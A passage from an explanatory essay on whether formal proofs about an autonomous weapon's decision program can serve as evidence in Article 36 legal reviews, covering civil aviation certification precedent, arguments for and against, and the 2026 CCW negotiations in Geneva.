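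- **Who or what supplies each belief, and what happens if that source fails?** The lawyer should ask in particular whether a person renews the authorisation or the console sends renewals by itself, since an automatic signal does not express anyone's consent.
- **Which distances and deadlines did the tool check, and which come from a separate calculation?** AJPF can confirm that the program waits for the belief "inZone", but the 30 metres came from arithmetic and flight tests.
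- **Which checks failed, and what did you change afterwards?** Repairing the program is normal. If the team changed the formula instead, somebody with legal authority should have agreed.
- **Has anyone outside the team repeated the check?** A second tool or an independent laboratory reduces the risk of a fault in the checker.
- **Which changes would bring this dossier back to me?** The answer should cover new orders and new surroundings as well as new software.
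- **How will the commander learn about these limits?** A restriction that stays in a file at the ministry will not prevent an unlawful attack.

If the manufacturer cites commercial confidentiality and refuses to answer questions about a proof's assumptions, the lawyer should count that against the evidence, because a proof with hidden assumptions is no better than the manufacturer's word. The lawyer can still approve the weapon on other grounds.

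### Proof in civil certification

Civil aviation offers a precedent for accepting proofs. American and European authorities recognise the DO-178C standard as a way to show that airborne software is acceptable. Its 2011 supplement on formal methods, DO-333, lets an applicant replace some tests with mathematical analysis if the applicant justifies the method, states its assumptions and shows that the tool can be trusted. Tests on the real aircraft computer are still necessary. Airbus has used proofs in place of some tests of small software units, including on the A380. This software is in service on civil aircraft, but it has fixed tasks and does not choose its own goals.

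Fisher and colleagues' 2020 certification framework extends the idea to autonomous systems. It sorts a system's behaviour into three layers, which need different evidence. Reactions are the quick responses that keep a vehicle stable and away from obstacles. Rules are the explicit requirements for known situations, such as the Rules of the Air. Principles guide the system when the rules conflict or do not cover a situation. For the invented aircraft, tests and control mathematics would cover the reactions, and model checking would cover the rules. The principles are the least settled part, and the dossier deliberately leaves them to a commander.

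The analogy with civil certification has limits. An airliner's regulator is independent of the manufacturer and the airline, and it applies published rules. In a weapons review, the state often judges a weapon that it also buys and uses. An enemy will also try to deceive the weapon's sensors, a threat that airliners don't normally face. Even so, the narrower question of whether a program keeps to stated limits is much the same in both fields. An independent team with security clearance could examine the proof without publishing the ROE.

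Armed forces have used formal methods too, but for safety and security. In 1991 Britain's defence ministry issued an interim standard that required them for safety-critical software in defence equipment. In 2004 the ministry began letting contractors choose the evidence for their safety case. In the 2010s the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, paid for formally verified software on an unmanned helicopter. Hired hackers who had access to a less important part of its computer could not take over the flight controls. Neither the British standards nor the DARPA project addressed whether an attack would be lawful.

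No state is publicly known to have accepted a formal proof as evidence in an Article 36 review, though one could have done so in secret. A company that offers a proof today has no public decision to cite, and the first reviewers to receive one will have to decide for themselves how much weight it deserves.

### The case for using proofs

Supporters can first argue that a proof covers cases testing could miss. Testers running one trial an hour, day and night, would need about 120 years to try every combination of twenty yes-or-no inputs. Simulators are far faster, but their users still have to choose which sequences of inputs to run. Rare combinations matter in a weapons review because a force may carry out thousands of missions and an enemy may create an unusual situation on purpose.

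Critics can fairly object that most of those combinations are irrelevant, and that the one that kills civilians may involve an input nobody included. Because inputs can be missing, the lawyer should ask what the environment model excludes. Testers overlook inputs too, so the objection doesn't support relying on testing alone.

The second advantage is that people can trace the reasons for an attack. If an aircraft hits the wrong vehicle, a record of its BDI program's beliefs and plans lets investigators tell a faulty classifier from a missing rule or a mistaken authorisation. *Rolling text* (2025), the working draft of the GGE on LAWS, called for effective internal mechanisms to investigate and report incidents that may involve violations of the law. The aircraft's record would help with that, though it comes from the agent's design more than from the proof.

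Preparing a proof can also improve the rules, because a commander has to settle what "current authorisation" means before the radio fails. Much of the benefit comes before the checker runs, so a state could get some of it by writing the orders precisely and testing the program in the normal way.

### Objections and replies

Many critics argue that the law of targeting requires a commander to judge what is reasonable in the circumstances at the time, whereas a program tests conditions that somebody chose beforehand. Suppose families fleeing a bombardment have stopped to rest in the shade of a radar vehicle. The vehicle is still a radar inside the zone, and the authorisation is still in force. Every condition in the program may hold, but the attack could still be unlawful.

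Supporters can answer that the proof need not replace anyone's judgement. In the dossier, it shows that the aircraft waits for a commander to judge the attack. That answer is good for a short attack that a person can watch, but weaker for a longer one, because a judgement made at launch may no longer fit the situation six hours later. If a weapon searches for targets for a whole day, a proof that somebody once approved the mission gives reviewers very little information about the attack it eventually makes.

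Another objection is that a program cannot comply with the law in the sense that a commander can, because it has no legal duties. The expert group's draft states that international humanitarian law imposes obligations on states, parties to conflicts and individuals, "not on machines". Critics fear that a commander will treat the word "proved" as permission to stop taking precautions, and will blame the engineers if civilians die.

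A well-made dossier can reduce that danger by making responsibilities more specific. If a commander sends the invented aircraft to attack two targets on one flight, the commander has breached the conditions. If the commander respects every limit but the position errors turn out to be 200 metres, investigators should look at the testers and the officials who accepted their evidence. The state remains responsible in both cases. But responsibility can be divided this way only if commanders receive the limits in plain language and have enough information to apply them. For example, a commander who cannot see 1.4 kilometres of road cannot comply with the first limit, however well trained.

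Because review practice is uneven and secretive, two states could review the same drone, reach opposite conclusions and publish neither. A government could also announce that it had proved mathematically that a weapon complies with the law, but withhold the formulas. In principle, outsiders can repeat a model check more easily than a lawyer's judgement, but they need the program, the formulas, the environment model and the tool. States have shown little willingness to share these. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye put on record on the last day of the expert group's work that the report should not be read as requiring anyone to share source code or training data.

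A state could publish its formulas and assumptions but keep the code secret. Outside lawyers could then object that a formula omits part of a rule, although they could not confirm that the program satisfies the formula. If the ROE are classified, the state may be unwilling to publish even the formulas. Allied states that buy the same weapon are more likely to exchange such material privately.

The most practical worry is that people will trust a formally verified weapon more than the proof justifies. In the invented dossier, four of the five formulas hold without qualification, but the formula about radar vehicles would hold even if the classifier labelled every bus a radar. A minister who read only the column of results would not know this.

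Supporters reply that test results can mislead in the same way, and that a proof at least comes with a list of assumptions. The list helps only if the engineers write it and somebody reads it. Requiring a limit on use beside each assumption is a reasonable safeguard, because officers must then account for the limit when they plan a mission. Reviewers should also reject phrases such as "proved lawful" and name the proved property instead. "Proved not to fire without believing that it holds authorisation" is clumsy, but it makes no claim about the target.

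### What states have agreed in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the CCW for more than ten years. In 2023 they asked the expert group to formulate elements of a possible instrument, but did not decide whether it would be binding. The group held 30 days of formal meetings and adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Aurel Sari explains in EJIL:Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that paragraph 25 of the report covers a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without a human operator intervening.

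Whether paragraph 25 covers a system depends on what the system can do. Shortly before the adoption, the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, put on record that a system's intended purpose and primary function do not matter. The text excludes attacks in which the people who plan or carry them out choose the specific target and the timing. A proof could help a state show that its weapon never attacks without such a choice. The proof would have to cover every mode of the weapon, because a single setting that lets the program choose the target or the timing would presumably bring the system within paragraph 25. The invented aircraft is probably covered too, since an officer confirms the target but the program picks the moment to fire.

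Sari points out that states might have to review equipment that is not a weapon in itself. A network may combine different sensors, analysis programs and launchers from one attack to the next, and each part might count as a component because it can contribute to an attack. A proof about one decision program would be harder to use in such a network, because the program's beliefs could come from a different source each time. The proof's assumptions would have to hold for every permitted combination.

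The report's draft of December 2025 said that states "should" conduct legal reviews, in a section on measures "in addition to their legal obligations". Stop Killer Robots objected to those words in *Box IV* (2026), the campaign's statement to the group in March, because it wanted the text to become legally binding. By the last day, according to Türkiye's statement, the reviews were in paragraph 37, one of several paragraphs that used "must". Türkiye accepted the wording on the understanding that it reflected existing obligations and bound each state only to the extent of that state's own obligations. As a state that is not party to Additional Protocol I, Türkiye also declined to acknowledge that the text reflected customary law.

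Under the December draft, states were asked to understand a weapon's capabilities and limitations through testing and evaluation, including realistic simulations of its use. They were also asked to conduct a new review after any modification that significantly affects how the weapon identifies, selects or engages targets, or its expected effects. The draft does not use the word "verification". In den Bosch presented the adopted report a week later, in a session recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. He described measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life and a requirement that people can understand its use and expected effects, but he did not mention testing by name. Austria complained at the same session that a few delegations had forced important deletions at the last minute.

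The Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), an account from the talks, reports that at the start of the week a clear majority supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Russia refused the word "negotiate", and in the early hours of 21 November, states settled for a decision to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". A reference to prohibitions and restrictions had also disappeared.

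The Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026) says that the conference's final document endorsed the expert group's elements, including the paragraph on legal reviews. The new instrument is to set out how international humanitarian law applies to these weapons and how states should implement it. The report mentions no separate provision on testing, verification or legal review in the conference's own decision. The expert group will meet for ten days a year, starting on 1 March 2027, and in 2028 it will recommend whether the instrument should be binding.

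Several of the endorsed elements resemble properties that engineers could check. States are to limit the types of target and the duration and area of an operation, and to make it possible, where feasible, to stop or disable the weapon. The elements do not specify what evidence would show that a weapon keeps to these limits. The ICRC had also wanted a ban on autonomous weapons whose behaviour people cannot predict. The proposal had wide support but did not reach the final text. Such a ban would have forced states to decide what counts as evidence of predictability, and formal proof would have been an obvious candidate for evidence about the decision program.
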